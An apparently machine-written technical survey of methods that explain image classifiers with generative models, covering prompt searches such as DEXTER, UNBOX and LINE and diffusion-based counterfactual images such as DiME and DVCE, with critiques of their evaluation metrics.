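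*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ, a method that stores free vectors alongside the real words of the prompt. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) describes a version for Stable Diffusion. At each update, the program finds the vocabulary vector nearest to each free vector, runs the model on these real words, computes the gradient there and applies it to the free vectors. Small updates can therefore add up until a different word becomes the nearest.

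Pennisi and colleagues also tried choosing a single word by optimizing a score for every word in the vocabulary. For "bee" in the robust ResNet-50, this produced "a picture of flower cluster". DEXTER extends this idea to several words and uses a language model to choose them.

### How DEXTER fills in a sentence

*DEXTER* starts from a sentence with blanks, either "a picture of a …" or a longer version that continues with "with … and …" until it has six blanks. BERT, a language model trained to predict missing words, fills them in. On its own, BERT would choose words that are likely in such a sentence, so DEXTER places a learned vector of 768 numbers before the sentence to change BERT's predictions. The optimizer adjusts only this vector, called a soft prompt. The soft prompt doesn't need to be readable, because BERT converts its effect into words.

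For each blank $i$, BERT outputs a logit $l_{ij}$ for every entry $j$ in its vocabulary of 30,522 words and word fragments. Always taking the highest logit would block the gradient, since a small change usually leaves the winner the same. Gumbel-softmax gets around this by adding random noise $g_{ij}$ to each logit and choosing the largest sum:

$$\hat t_i = \arg\max_j \,(l_{ij} + g_{ij}), \qquad g_{ij} = -\log(-\log u_{ij}),$$

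where each $u_{ij}$ is a random number between 0 and 1. With this kind of noise, each word wins exactly as often as its softmax probability says. The forward pass uses the winning word, while the backward pass treats the choice as a softmax of the noisy logits.

Suppose "tree", "house" and "lake" have logits 2, 1 and 0, which give them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding noise values of −0.2, 1.4 and 0.5 gives sums of 1.8, 2.4 and 0.5, so the prompt uses "house", which has the highest sum. The diffusion model makes the image from "house" alone, but the optimizer computes the gradient as if the prompt were 32% "tree", 59% "house" and 9% "lake". This gradient estimates whether another word would have been better.

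BERT and CLIP number their words differently, and some of BERT's entries don't exist in CLIP's vocabulary of 49,408. A fixed matrix of zeros and ones translates between them. Each row stands for a BERT entry and has a single 1 in the column of the matching CLIP entry. If there is no match, the row is all zeros and the blank contributes a meaningless vector, so the optimization moves away from that entry. This limits the explanation to words that both models store as a single entry.

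CLIP's text encoder processes the completed sentence, Stable Diffusion 1.4 generates an image in four denoising steps, and the classifier scores it. The loss is $-a$ for a hidden unit with activation $a$ and $-\log p$ for a class with probability $p$. Its gradient passes back through all three models to the soft prompt.

### Weak gradients and remembered words

In preliminary experiments with this loss alone, the gradient that reached the soft prompt was so small that the search slowed or failed to converge. Backpropagation multiplies the sensitivities of all the networks along the path, so if five stages each reduced the gradient to a tenth, only a hundred-thousandth would remain. The discrete words probably make this worse, because most small changes to the soft prompt leave the words and the image unchanged.

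*DEXTER* therefore adds a shorter path. For each blank, the program remembers the word with the best record so far, called a pseudo-label, and rewards BERT for predicting it. If $s_{i,y_i}$ is the probability that BERT gives to the remembered word $y_i$, the full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{act}} - \sum_i \log s_{i,y_i},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{act}}$ is the classifier loss. The gradient of the second term passes only through BERT. If BERT gives the remembered word a probability of 1%, this gradient has a size of 0.99 at the word's logit, however weak the signal from the classifier is.

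Each update uses a single random image, so a word can get a low loss by luck. The program therefore replaces the remembered word only if the new word's average loss over all its appearances is lower than the best loss so far. Suppose the best loss is 2.0 and a new word has had losses of 3.2, 3.4 and 0.9. Its average is 2.5, so it doesn't replace the remembered word. The rule doesn't protect against luck on a word's first appearance, however. If the 0.9 had come first, the average would have been 0.9 and the new word would have replaced the remembered one.

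For the class "patio", one search began with unrelated words such as "head", "book" and "man", moved on to "tree", "window" and "house", and then reached "courtyard", "terrace" and finally "patio". The search found the right subject, but a prompt that ends with the class name does little to explain why the classifier recognizes patios.

The ablation study used 30 ImageNet classes and the robust ResNet-50. In 15 of the classes, the five most important neurons were all core, and in the other 15, they were all spurious. For each class, the researchers generated 100 images from the final prompt and counted how many the classifier assigned to that class.

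| Prompt | Spurious classes | Core classes | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word, classifier loss only | 11.1% | 36.3% | 23.7% |
| One word, with pseudo-labels | 34.0% | 53.9% | 43.9% |
| Several words, classifier loss only | 15.5% | 8.1% | 11.8% |
| Several words, with pseudo-labels | 63.0% | 87.9% | 75.4% |

Pseudo-labels improved both kinds of prompt, and the longer one succeeded only with them. Without them, extra blanks probably add unrelated words to the image. Results varied widely between classes, and a prompt with only the class name already averaged 64.7%.

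The study doesn't test pseudo-labels without the classifier's gradient. This omission is important because the pseudo-labels make the method partly trial and error. BERT generates words at random, the classifier scores the images, and the program steers BERT towards the best words so far. This part would work without the gradient, so the ablation doesn't show how much the gradient contributes.

In a smaller test on eight classes, one learned vector in front of the sentence gave a mean of 87.8%, while ten gave 44.5%. The researchers attribute this to the larger search space and weaker gradient signal. When they started searches from a misleading remembered word, such as "lion" for "tiger", the mean over the 30 classes was 76.8%, about the same as before. The starting word seems to matter little, but this test doesn't measure the overall influence of BERT and Stable Diffusion, which still affect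 every later step.

Optimizing a prompt took about 10 minutes per class in experiments with three H100 graphics cards. At that rate, the 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about a week, one after another. Every step from the prompt to the classifier must also be differentiable. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) points out that this takes a lot of memory and often limits such methods to older image generators. It searches for prompts without gradients instead. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) also searches without gradients, for classifiers that reveal only their output probabilities.

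### Words and pictures for hidden units

For hidden units, *DEXTER* uses the short sentence with one blank and 2,000 updates. In its user study, 100 crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk each judged 15 images made by DEXTER or DiffExplainer for neurons of the robust ResNet-50. They saw each image next to a photograph with the region important to the neuron highlighted. They then chose what the two had in common, such as shape, colour, texture, meaning or context, or answered that they shared nothing.

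Participants more often saw similarities of meaning and context in DEXTER's images, and similarities of shape, colour and texture in DiffExplainer's. They answered "none" less often for DEXTER. The overall difference was statistically significant ($p = 0.032$). However, the study measured resemblance to a highlighted region and did not test whether the images activate the neuron. DEXTER's images show nameable things, which probably makes similarities of meaning easier to find. Participants saw no images made for a different neuron, so the study does not show how often people find similarities by chance.

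Zaigrajew and colleagues compared DiffExplainer and DEXTER on the same network. DiffExplainer often reached higher activations but produced visual artifacts, while DEXTER's images were cleaner. DEXTER's words were often too coarse. It labeled four of the five most important neurons for the class "daisy" as "daisy" and the other as "flower", which doesn't explain how the neurons differ. For "bathing cap", the labels were "child", "shoulder", "look", "baby" and "population", but "look" and "population" hardly describe anything visible.

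Zhou and colleagues found an even larger gap on DINOv3. For one feature that seems to respond to wing-like shapes, DiffExplainer's soft prompt reached an activation of 16.5, while DEXTER's best result was 1.4. Across 100 features, soft prompts averaged 15.3 and guided diffusion averaged 16.2. In the rating study, however, soft-prompt images averaged 1.95 out of 4, compared with 2.92 for guided diffusion. Part of this difference may come from the diffusion models, since the soft prompts used a text-to-image model and guided diffusion used one trained on ImageNet.

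Zhou and colleagues explain the weakness of prompts as an information bottleneck. Of all distributions with a given average activation, the one that guided diffusion aims for, $q^*(x) \propto p(x)\exp(\lambda\,a(x))$, departs least from natural images. For any prompt whose images $q$ reach at least the same average activation, they prove that

$$D(q \,\|\, p) \;\ge\; D(q^* \,\|\, p) + D(q \,\|\, q^*),$$

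where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another and is zero if they are the same.

Suppose 0.5% of natural images show zebras, 0.5% show striped shirts and 99% show neither. A unit has an activation of 5 for stripes and 0 otherwise. To reach an average activation of 4, $q^*$ contains 40% zebras, 40% shirts and 20% other images. A prompt that gives 80% zebras and 20% other images reaches the same average, but its distance from natural images is 3.74, compared with 3.19 for $q^*$. The difference of 0.55 equals the prompt's distance from $q^*$. More importantly, someone who saw only the prompt's images would not learn that the unit also responds to striped shirts.

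The theorem doesn't give the size of this distance for real prompts, and it doesn't imply that prompts produce low activations. It also applies to soft prompts, which reached high activations. DEXTER must therefore have failed on the wing feature for another reason. Either no word that fits the blank activates the feature strongly, or the search missed one that does.

### From images to a written report

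A few words may not be enough to describe a class, so *DEXTER* also produces a written report. During a search of up to 5,000 updates with the long sentence, it collects 50 images that the classifier assigns to the target class. GPT-4o mini, which processes both images and text, describes each image in one sentence. *DEXTER* then gives a second instance of GPT-4o mini the class name and the captions, but not the images, and instructs it to work out which attributes the classifier uses and end with a verdict on whether the class is biased.

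Each stage can introduce errors. The captioning model has no information about what activated the classifier, so it also describes details that came only from the diffusion model. It is instructed to describe ethnic features and age whenever the image shows a person, so these attributes are likely to appear in the report whether or not the classifier responds to them. The report model then infers causes from what appears often in the captions. It receives no captions of images that the classifier rejected, so it has no way to compare how common an attribute is there. Because it has the class name, it can also fill gaps with general knowledge of what the class looks like or which biases are common.

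The researchers checked the reports by adding visual details from them to a prompt with the class name. Across the 30 classes, the share of images that the classifier recognized rose from 64.7% to 81.1%. It rose for 20 classes, stayed at 100% for seven and fell for three. The clearest failure was "rifle", where details including people in dark clothing lowered the share from 85% to 68%.

The average improvement suggests that most of the details are useful. The classifier may respond to them, or they may help Stable Diffusion draw the right object. For "puck", the classifier recognized none of the images generated from the class name alone, but it recognized 79% when the prompt also mentioned ice hockey play. The classifier may rely on the players and the ice, or Stable Diffusion may not have drawn a hockey puck until the prompt mentioned hockey.

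Comparing classifiers has a similar problem. According to the reports, "jeep" is biased in an ordinary ResNet-50 but not in the robust one, which suggests that the classifier affects the result. "Baseball player" was reported as biased in all four classifiers tested, and the researchers suspect a bias in the classifiers' training dataset. But the same diffusion model generated all the images and the same language model wrote all the reports, so either could also have caused the shared result.

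## Searching for prompts with a language model

The gradient in *DEXTER* has to pass through the classifier and every denoising step before it reaches the prompt. Searching by trial and error needs no gradient. A language model proposes a description, a diffusion model generates an image from it, and the classifier scores the image. The language model then receives the score as text and proposes a new description. This search works even on a commercial classifier that returns only probabilities, and it can use any image generator.

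The search relies on the language model's general knowledge instead of the gradient. If a picture of huskies in snow slightly raises the score for some unknown class, the language model may suggest adding a sled. Following the gradient would rarely lead from huskies to a sled. But the content of the explanation can now come from the classifier, the diffusion model or the language model.

### How UNBOX turns a score into instructions

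UNBOX, the method of Carnemolla and colleagues, starts from the prompt "a picture of a random object". At each step $t$, the fast image generator FLUX.1-schnell draws one image from the current prompt, and the classifier gives the target class a probability $s_t$. UNBOX derives two signals from this number. The trend compares it with a moving average of earlier scores:

$$T_t = s_t - \bar s_{t-1}, \qquad \bar s_{t-1} = \alpha\, s_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\bar s_{t-2}.$$

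A trend above 0.0001 counts as "up", one below −0.0001 as "down" and anything between as "flat". The intensity, $I_t = \max(0,\; 0.01 - s_t)$, measures how far the probability is below 1%. UNBOX labels it "strong", "moderate" or "micro", and the label sets how much the prompt should change, roughly as a learning rate does in gradient methods. A lookup table then turns the trend and intensity labels into a short instruction in plain English.

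Two copies of the language model gpt-oss-120b use this instruction to revise the prompt. One, the feedback agent, reads the instruction and the current prompt and suggests edits. The other, the updater agent, applies the edits and returns a new prompt of at most 20 words.

Without a record of earlier attempts, the search tended to drop promising ideas and repeat earlier ones. UNBOX therefore gives the feedback agent the last ten prompts with their feedback, along with a longer-term memory. Whenever a prompt reaches a probability of 1%, the program stores it, splits it into meaningful words, and draws and scores each word on its own. It keeps the five highest-scoring words as the explanation of the class. The search ends when the classifier assigns ten images in a row to the target class, or after 1,000 steps.

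This example iteration uses invented scores for the class "dog sled", with $\alpha = 0.5$. The last score was 0.0010 and the average before it was 0.0004, so the new average is 0.0007. The prompt "a husky standing in snow" now scores 0.0040. The trend is $0.0040 - 0.0007 = 0.0033$, which counts as "up", and the intensity is $0.01 - 0.0040 = 0.0060$, which we can take as "moderate". The instruction is that the prompt is on the right track but needs further changes. The feedback agent suggests adding something the dogs might pull, and the updater writes "huskies and a sled in snow".

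Suppose the next image scores 0.03. This is above 0.01, so the program stores the prompt and tests its words separately. If "sled" scores 0.20, "huskies" 0.05 and "snow" 0.002, "sled" goes to the top of the list.

The thresholds make the search coarse. UNBOX treats a ninefold rise in probability from 0.00001 to 0.00009 as no change. Once the probability exceeds 1%, the intensity is always zero, although the classifier may still give other classes nearly 99% of the probability. Each prompt also gets only one image, so an image that scores unusually high or low by chance can mislead the language model.

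A step takes about 15 seconds on two H100 graphics cards, so a search that uses all 1,000 steps takes more than four hours for one class.

### Similarity to the class name

Carnemolla and colleagues tested UNBOX on the 30 ImageNet classes from the DEXTER experiments. They joined the five words for each class, encoded them with a text model and measured how similar the result was to the encoded class name.

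This kind of measure comes from *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022), which is also one of the methods compared. CLIP-Dissect records a neuron's activation on a collection of photographs, uses CLIP to rate how well each word in a list fits each photograph, and picks the word whose ratings best match the activations. WWW, another method compared, also uses photographs to label neurons. A second test measured how well the five words matched validation photographs of the class.

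| Method | Access required | Class name, ResNet50 | Class name, ViT-B/16 | Photographs, ResNet50 | Photographs, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | Weights and images | 0.77 | 0.27 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| WWW | Weights and images | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.63 |
| DEXTER | Weights | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| UNBOX | Probabilities only | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Random words | None | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

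UNBOX did better than DEXTER on every measure with far less access to the classifier. It also came closest to the class names for the transformer, though WWW matched the photographs better. The comparison with CLIP-Dissect and WWW is uneven. Both methods had already used the validation photographs to choose their words, which helps them in the second test, but only one of their five words described the class output itself. The other four described neurons in the penultimate layer.

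The long-term memory seems to matter a lot, but the evidence is limited to ten classes. Similarity to the class name was 0.50 with the trend alone, still 0.50 with the intensity added, and 0.90 with the long-term memory added as well. The 0.90 is far above the averages for all 30 classes, so these ten were probably easy.

The larger problem is that a method can get a perfect score by printing the class name. Oikarinen and Weng showed that the measure depends strongly on which words the method can choose from. With the same ResNet-50, neurons and photographs, CLIP-Dissect's average similarity was 0.53 when it chose from 20,000 common English words and 0.97 when it chose from the ImageNet class names.

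For the class "space bar", UNBOX found that the ViT responds to scenes of typing, whether or not the key is visible. The words "typing", "hands" and "keyboard" would describe this better than "space bar", but they would get a lower score. The ResNet50's "snorkel" class similarly responded to water, waves and marine animals. Carnemolla and colleagues acknowledge that a low similarity may reflect a real bias in the classifier. It may equally reflect a failed search, and the score can't be used to distinguish the two. The paper also compares the words with captions of training photographs, where UNBOX scored 0.63 and 0.45. Words for typical surroundings score well in this comparison, but again whether or not the classifier uses those surroundings.

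A language model makes this problem worse because it can often guess the class from a few hints. Once the prompt names the class, the diffusion model draws the object in its usual surroundings, the class probability jumps, and the search stops without testing which part of the picture raised the probability.

In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built 130 recognition models that depend on a known attribute as well as the object, such as a bird detector whose score drops unless there is a beach in the picture. To identify the attribute, their language-model agent proposes one and tests it on two sets of generated images, both showing the object but only one showing the attribute. If the scores hardly differ, the agent revises its proposal, for up to ten rounds. These revisions improved its descriptions.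 When applied to CLIP, the agent found that the model recognizes teachers partly by the classroom behind them.

### From candidate labels to a loop for neurons

Hidden neurons have no class names, so researchers have mostly started from the photographs that activate them. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) caption these photographs and use GPT-3.5 to summarize the captions as five candidate concepts. They then generate ten images of each concept with Stable Diffusion and choose a concept based on how highly its images rank by activation and how closely they resemble the original photographs.

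Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, use generated images for a stricter check. GPT-4V looks at a grid of strongly activating photographs and proposes a concept $c$. Another language model lists close relatives of it, such as other dog breeds for "golden retriever". A diffusion model then draws 50 examples $E_c$ and 50 counterexamples $E_{\bar c}$, and the score is the share of pairs in which the example activates the neuron more:

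$$s(c) = \frac{1}{|E_c|\,|E_{\bar c}|}\sum_{x_1 \in E_c}\sum_{x_2 \in E_{\bar c}} \mathbf{1}\big[a(x_1) > a(x_2)\big].$$

If a neuron responds equally to all dogs, the label "golden retriever" scores only about 0.5, which shows that it is too narrow. The method produced an interpretable concept for 99 of the first 100 class outputs of a ResNet50, compared with 11 for an earlier method, FALCON. The standard for "interpretable" was fairly loose, however, since the outputs for great white sharks, tiger sharks and hammerheads all received the label "sharks".

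Both methods make a single pass, so they can't recover if every candidate is poor. Hoang and colleagues suggested feeding the score back to improve the concept. LINE, by Zaigrajew and colleagues, uses such a loop with a simpler score. LINE needs the neuron's activation but no weights or gradients.

LINE first averages the neuron's activation over 50 photographs of each ImageNet class. It puts the five class names with the highest averages and five random ones on a scoreboard. Stable Diffusion XL generates five images for each name, with varied camera angles and lighting, and the name's score is the neuron's average activation on those images. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, then uses the scoreboard to generate a new concept of one to three words, which LINE illustrates and scores in the same way. After ten rounds, the language model generates one more concept that summarizes the top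 three. The concept with the highest score becomes the neuron's label.

For one neuron in a ResNet50 trained on scene photographs, the scoreboard began with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. The second proposal, "flat surface", scored 0.11, but the third, "weightlifting", scored 1.46. The remaining rounds produced variations such as "heavy bar" and "iron", none of which scored above 0.72, and the summary "table-based exercise" scored 0.66. The language model drew on the pool table for "flat surface" and for the summary, but its other proposals after "weightlifting" were all about strength training. It never proposed a room, although a home recreation room may contain both a pool table and weights. Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that this tendency to pursue only the highest-scoring idea is a limitation for neurons that respond to several things.

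They evaluated 100 neurons in each of six vision models. One benchmark generates images of the label and measures how often they activate the neuron more than ordinary photographs do (AUC). A second benchmark uses only real photographs. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, rates how well the label fits each photograph, and the benchmark measures how strongly these ratings correlate with the neuron's activations. The table also includes INVERT, which chooses among ImageNet class names.

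| Method | AUC, generated images | Correlation, real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| LINE with a different image generator | 0.93 | 0.046 |
| Best label on LINE's starting scoreboard | 0.90 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Method of Bai and colleagues | 0.76 | 0.041 |

The AUC results favour LINE because LINE chooses labels by nearly the same quantity, average activation on generated images, and by default uses the same generator as the benchmark. Switching generators reduced the lead only slightly. (A software bug lowered the results for Bai and colleagues' method on the transformers.)

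More surprisingly, the third row shows that LINE's starting labels account for about half of its lead over CLIP-Dissect in AUC, before the language model has proposed anything. On real photographs, the loop adds almost nothing. This fits with the origin of the winning labels, since on average only 25% came from the language model and the rest were ImageNet class names. The loop is more useful when the starting list is poor. With only a tenth of the class names available, it supplied up to 58% of the labels, and AUC fell by at most 0.06.

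All the correlations are tiny. A correlation of 0.047 means that the label accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in activation. A high correlation is unlikely because most photographs have little to do with any one label. But joining LINE's top three concepts with "and" raised the correlation to 0.072, so a single label leaves out some of what the neurons respond to.

Choosing by average activation can also produce an odd label. LINE labelled another neuron in the scene network "miniskirt", which scored 1.28, just above "washbasin" at about 1.22. CLIP-Dissect labelled the same neuron "bathroom", which had an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for "miniskirt". LINE has no counterexamples to test whether a miniskirt affects the neuron's activation.

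Labelling a neuron takes between six and nine minutes on average, and generating images accounts for 88% of that time. At the speed measured for the scene-trained ResNet50, labelling all 2,048 neurons in its penultimate layer would take almost ten days.

### Features that words describe badly

Gradient guidance can tilt a stripe by a few degrees or make a green slightly more yellow. A language model can describe such changes in a prompt, but the diffusion model may not draw them accurately, and the next random image may differ in many other ways. If a unit depends on such details, rewording the prompt hardly changes its score.

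Carnemolla and colleagues observed this with "howler monkey". Many ImageNet photographs of these monkeys show dense foliage with subtle textures and shapes, which are hard to put into words. The probability gave only a weak, noisy signal, and the search oscillated without settling on a description. LINE had similar trouble with a hidden neuron important for the class "bathing cap". It labelled the neuron "graduation attire" but reached a lower activation than DiffExplainer's soft prompts. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this both to the neuron being hard to describe and to the starting class names being unrelated to its feature.

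Failure is easy to notice in such cases, but harder to notice when the search finds an object that happens to contain the feature. For one neuron in the scene network, LINE's best label was "rapeseed", a crop with bright yellow flowers, and in one run the second best was "bee eater", a colourful bird. CLIP-Dissect's label was "green". The neuron may respond to a combination of colours, but "rapeseed" has an AUC of 0.99, so the score does not indicate that the label could be wrong. The same applies to LINE's results in early layers, which mostly detect colours and textures. Its average AUC stayed above 0.8 even there, but a label can score that high just by naming an object with the right texture.

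*Letting the neural code speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much words can capture about what a neuron responds to. The study used networks that predict how neurons in macaque visual areas V1 and V4 respond to images. V1 mainly detects edges and fine patterns, while V4 responds to combinations of shape, colour and texture. For each neuron, a language model read captions of the 15 most and 15 least activating ImageNet images and described what excites and what suppresses the neuron. An image generator then produced images from both descriptions.

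Images of the exciting features drove more than 96% of neurons in both V1 and V4 above the 95th percentile of their predicted responses to natural images. Random photographs did this for about 10% of neurons. Descriptions of suppressing features worked for 97.6% of V4 neurons but only 56% of V1 neurons, perhaps because simple visual patterns are harder to put into words.

Lad and colleagues also shifted, scaled and rotated the generated images to suit each neuron, so the descriptions didn't have to specify the exact angle of an edge. The success in V1 therefore doesn't mean that the words captured everything, since that angle is much of what distinguishes one V1 neuron from another.

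## Counterfactual images made by guided denoising

A visual counterfactual helps explain why a classifier gave one particular photograph its label, whereas a prompt or a set of generated images can only describe what a class looks like to the classifier in general. It is a realistic edit of the photograph that changes it just enough for the classifier to assign it to another class. For example, adding black and white stripes to a picture of a horse might be enough to change its label to "zebra".

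Guided denoising suits counterfactual images because the diffusion model can redraw parts of a photograph while the classifier's gradient steers the changes.

### Validity, closeness and realism

Augustin and colleagues set three requirements for a counterfactual image. The classifier must assign it to the target class with high probability (validity), it must differ from the original photograph no more than necessary (closeness), and it must look like a natural image (realism). An adversarial example is valid, extremely close to the photograph, and just as real to a person's eye. A useful counterfactual must therefore also show recognizable features of the target class.

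The usual measure of validity is the flip rate, the share of images that the classifier under study assigns to the target class. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, also test the images on other classifiers, which they call oracles. If the oracles also assign an image to the target class, it probably shows features of that class and doesn't merely fool one network. Oracles trained on the same photographs may make the same errors, so their agreement is not proof.

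The $\ell_1$ distance between the original image and the counterfactual is the sum of the absolute differences between their pixel values, and the $\ell_2$ distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Changing one value by 1 and changing 100 values by 0.1 both give an $\ell_2$ distance of 1, but the $\ell_1$ distances are 1 and 10. Penalizing $\ell_1$ therefore favours a few clear changes over many faint ones. LPIPS, a perceptual distance, compares the two images' activations in a trained network and agrees better with human judgements of similarity than $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ does.

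For faces, researchers also use a second network to count how many attributes, such as hair colour or glasses, have changed, and treat a low count as good. Jeanneret and colleagues object that many attributes are correlated in real data. If a smile classifier also relies on an attribute that often accompanies smiling, an informative counterfactual should change that attribute too, which raises the count. They propose comparing the correlations among the changes with those among the dataset's labels. On this measure, DiME scored only slightly better than DiVE, an older method that edits a generator's compressed code (2.30 against 2.36, where lower is better). DiME's lead was much larger on the attribute count, at 3.72 against 4.63. But a method can score well on the new measure by reproducing the dataset's correlations, whether or not the classifier uses them.

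According to *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025), earlier evaluations focused on minimal change and image quality, neither of which depends on what the classifier has learned.

### Why plain FID rewards an unchanged image

The standard measure of realism is FID, which summarizes the network features of each set of images by their mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ and computes

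$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r - \mu_g\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big),$$

where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. Many evaluations of counterfactuals use the original photographs as the real set. A method that returns every photograph unchanged then gets a perfect score of 0, and any method benefits from leaving most pixels alone.

In *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) split the photographs into two halves, change one half and compare the results with the other, so that no changed photograph is compared with a set containing its original. They repeat this ten times and call the average sFID. On smiles, their method ACE had an FID of 1.27 against 3.17 for DiME, but the sFIDs were much closer, at 3.97 and 4.89. Unchanged photographs would still score well on sFID because both halves contain the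 same kind of picture.

The crossover test by Augustin and colleagues penalizes leaving photographs unchanged. They divide groups of related ImageNet classes into two sets, turn photographs from each set into classes from the other, and compare the results with real photographs from the target set. Unchanged photographs have an FID of 41.5, so a much lower value requires features of the new classes. Adversarial changes could still affect the result. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* warns that standard FID can miss them and adds a version that uses features from an adversarially robust network.

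### Starting from a partly noised photograph

Counterfactual methods add some noise to the photograph, which obscures detail but preserves the layout, and then denoise it with guidance. Starting from pure noise would discard the photograph entirely. Adding more noise allows larger changes but makes it harder to stay close to the original.

DiME, which fully denoises the image at every step before the classifier scores it, begins with 60 of 200 steps' worth of noise. Its guidance follows the gradient of a loss with three terms:

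$$L = \lambda_c\, L_{\text{class}} + 30\, L_{\text{perc}} + 0.05\, \ell_1.$$

The first term is low when the classifier scores the target class highly. The perceptual term $L_{\text{perc}}$ compares network features of the current image and the photograph, and the last term compares their pixels. DiME first runs with $\lambda_c = 8$. If the classifier's decision hasn't changed, DiME runs again with 10, and then with 15 if 10 also fails.

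Jeanneret and colleagues tested DiME on small CelebA face images, with a DenseNet classifier that judged whether a person was smiling or young. DiME flipped 97.6% of the smile decisions and 98.9% of the age decisions. For smiles, its FID was 3.17, compared with 29.4 for DiVE, which flipped only 44.6% of decisions with its original settings. Some of this improvement is probably because DiME doesn't have to compress the photograph into a compact code and rebuild it.

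A smaller test compared different sources for the guidance:

| Source of the class gradient | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| None, only noising and denoising | 8.6% |
| The noisy image | 19.7% |
| The original photograph, at every step | 70.0% |
| The fully denoised image (DiME) | 97.9% |

The classifier's gradient causes most of the flips. But the diffusion model alone flipped about one decision in twelve, so a flip does not by itself show that guidance had any effect.

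DiME is also sensitive to its settings. With the defaults, it flipped only 41% of decisions on larger faces, and Jeanneret and colleagues had to raise the class weight to reach 97%. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison on three pairs of similar ImageNet classes in which DiME flipped no decisions.

### Normalized gradients in DVCE

The method of Augustin and colleagues, DVCE, divides each gradient by its length, so that the same weights suit different images and classifiers. Let $u_c$ be the normalized gradient of the target class's log-probability and $u_d$ that of the $\ell_1$ distance to the photograph. Both pass through the one-step clean estimate. The mean of each denoising step becomes

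$$\mu' = \mu + \Sigma\,\lVert\mu\rVert\,(0.1\,u_c - 0.15\,u_d).$$

If the variance $\Sigma$ were 0.01 for every pixel, the class term would move the mean by 0.1% of the mean's length in one step, regardless of the original gradient's length. The class term therefore never weakens, even when the classifier is already certain of the target class.

DVCE starts denoising at step 100 of 200. With the linear noise schedule given at the beginning, the noise at that step would far outweigh the photograph, but its broad layout survives. Starting later, with only a quarter of the steps left, sometimes allowed too little change. For one image of a Siamese cat, the probability of the target class "Egyptian cat" reached 76% with a quarter of the steps and 99% with half.

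The main comparison is with sparse pixel-space counterfactuals and Blended Diffusion. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko et al., 2022) introduced the first method, which uses no generator. It maximizes the target class's probability by changing pixels within a fixed distance of the photograph, which produces meaningful changes only for robust classifiers. Blended Diffusion is an image-editing method that uses the same diffusion model as DVCE but multiplies the raw gradients by fixed weights. One of its settings gave a target-class probability of 77% when turning a lynx into a cheetah but only 5% when turning a weasel into a guinea pig. DVCE reached at least 99% for both with a single setting.

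All three methods explained the same robust ResNet50, so DVCE did not need cone projection. FID is from the crossover test.

| Method | Mean confidence in the target class | $\ell_1$ distance | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 0.93 | 12,799 | 0.35 | 17.6 |
| Sparse pixel-space counterfactuals | 0.95 | 5,139 | 0.20 | 25.6 |
| Blended Diffusion | 0.83 | 35,678 | 0.58 | 27.9 |

The diffusion prior made DVCE's images more realistic than those from the pixel-based methods at similar confidence, but the changes were more than twice as large by $\ell_1$ distance. DVCE and Blended Diffusion have the same prior, so comparing them shows how much the way of applying guidance matters. None of these numbers apply to ordinary classifiers, which DVCE was mainly designed for.

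Twenty researchers from machine learning and related fields also judged the images. For each photograph, they saw one counterfactual from each method and selected those that had meaningful features of the target class, looked realistic, or showed subtle but understandable changes.

| Method | Meaningful | Realistic | Subtle |
|---|---|---|---|
| DVCE | 62.0% | 34.7% | 45.0% |
| Sparse pixel-space counterfactuals | 48.4% | 24.6% | 50.6% |
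| Blended Diffusion | 38.7% | 52.2% | 31.0% |

Blended Diffusion had the worst FID but ranked first for realism, mainly because it often failed to make the requested change. For example, it left a siamang, a black gibbon, practically unchanged when it should have turned it into a gorilla. 80% of participants found the result realistic, but only 20% found it meaningful. A jellyfish that should have become brain coral also looked realistic but showed no coral. Participants were asked only whether the image looked real, so failed edits could score well, as they can on plain FID. Even so, participants found only about a third of DVCE's images realistic, which was unexpected given its good FID.

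### A systematic test of the design choices

Väth and colleagues tested DVCE on seven classifiers, generating 92,400 images from 300 ImageNet photographs. They switched off cone projection and the one-step clean estimate, separately and together. One classifier was an AlexNet (a small early convolutional network) with random weights. Its gradients contain no information about the classes, so any class features in the images made with it must have another source.

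The table covers five classifiers and pairs of similar classes, such as cheetah and leopard. Agreement is the share of images that other trained classifiers (oracles) also assigned to the target class. Each range runs from the oracle with the lowest agreement to the one with the highest.

| Classifier under study | Flip rate | Agreement | Agreement without cone projection | Flip rate without the clean estimate |
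|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet50 | 84% | 66–76% | 65–76% | 84% |
| ConvNeXt | 95% | 28–54% | 1–20% | 37% |
| Swin | 90% | 30–64% | 1–28% | 35% |
| AlexNet | 99% | 32–43% | 3–10% | 91% |
| AlexNet, random weights | 0% | 14–23% | 0–4% | 0% |

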